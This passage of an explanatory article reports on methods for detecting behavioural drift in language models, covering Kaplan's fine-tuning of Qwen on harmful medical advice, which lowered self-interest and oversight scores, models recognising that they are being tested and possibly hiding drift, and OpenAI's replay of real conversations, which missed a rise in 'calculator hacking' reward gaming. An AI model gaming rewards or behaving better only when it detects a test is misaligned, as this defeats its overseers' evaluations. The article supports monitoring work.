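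To measure the noise, Kaplan put every question to each version twice. The two self-interest scores typically differed by about three percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero for two of 40 versions, as expected by chance. When the labelling model graded the same answers again, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Most of the noise therefore came from the tested models, so adding new questions would improve precision more than using a better labelling model. Rewording existing questions helps less, because a model tends to answer the different wordings alike.

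The smallest drift that the test has an 80% chance of detecting is 2.8 standard errors. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model that can reason before it answers, this was about three points on self-interest. With reasoning switched off, Qwen gave fewer aligned answers and varied more, and the smallest detectable drift rose to between 6.5 and 8 points. Halving that drift would take four times as many questions.

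Kaplan then caused drift on purpose by training Qwen on 6,000 answers to medical questions, some or all of them subtly harmful. In a preliminary run covering seven dimensions of behaviour, the overall aligned share fell by 2.6 points after training on harmful answers only. The interval ran from a fall of 8.2 to a rise of 2.4, so a team tracking the overall score would have found no clear change. But the score for self-interest fell by about 18 points and the score for oversight by about 16, though the oversight result was borderline. Kaplan chose self-interest for the main experiment because its fall was large. Selecting a result this way tends to exaggerate the effect, so he wrote new questions, which showed a fall of 12 points.

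The model's settings mattered even more. The table shows the change in self-interest answers compared with a version Kaplan trained only on correct medical advice.

| Share of harmful training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

At 75%, the model would pass a test with reasoning on and fail badly without it. A company that shortens or disables reasoning to save money would therefore need to repeat the test with its own settings.

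The judge can be imperfect as long as the same one is used each time, because a bias that affects both versions equally cancels out. It will still miss a change that falls entirely within its blind spots. Kaplan tested only two small models and only drift from deliberate training, so it isn't known how well the method detects a provider's ordinary updates.

### When the model recognises the test

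A fixed test can also fail if the model recognises it and behaves better than usual. Kaplan's questions are easy to recognise. Two judge models rated them 6 out of 7 on average for how likely they were to come from a test. On 11% to 15% of the questions, the reasoning of the original Qwen and its medically trained versions mentioned being tested.

Kaplan found no sign that this affected the results. Answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests showed no more or less drift than answers to the others. That is only mildly reassuring, because nearly all the questions looked like tests and he had no real user questions for comparison. He acknowledges that the method can't rule out the possibility that a model is hiding its drift on purpose.

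OpenAI's method replays recent real conversations with a new model, which makes the test harder to recognise. The new model suspected a test about as often as models do in ordinary use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* looked at 13 cases in which the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. Replaying conversations had correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while deliberately difficult prompts had done so in seven.

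Replaying was less reliable at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it was no better on average than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors seem to have come from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as in the tools available to the model.

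Teams that want to track drift could replay the same conversations every month to keep the comparison fair, and use real ones to make the test harder to recognise. They would also need to add new conversations as people's use of the product changes. A set from early 2024 might have contained few requests for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI says had become much more common by the April 2025 update.
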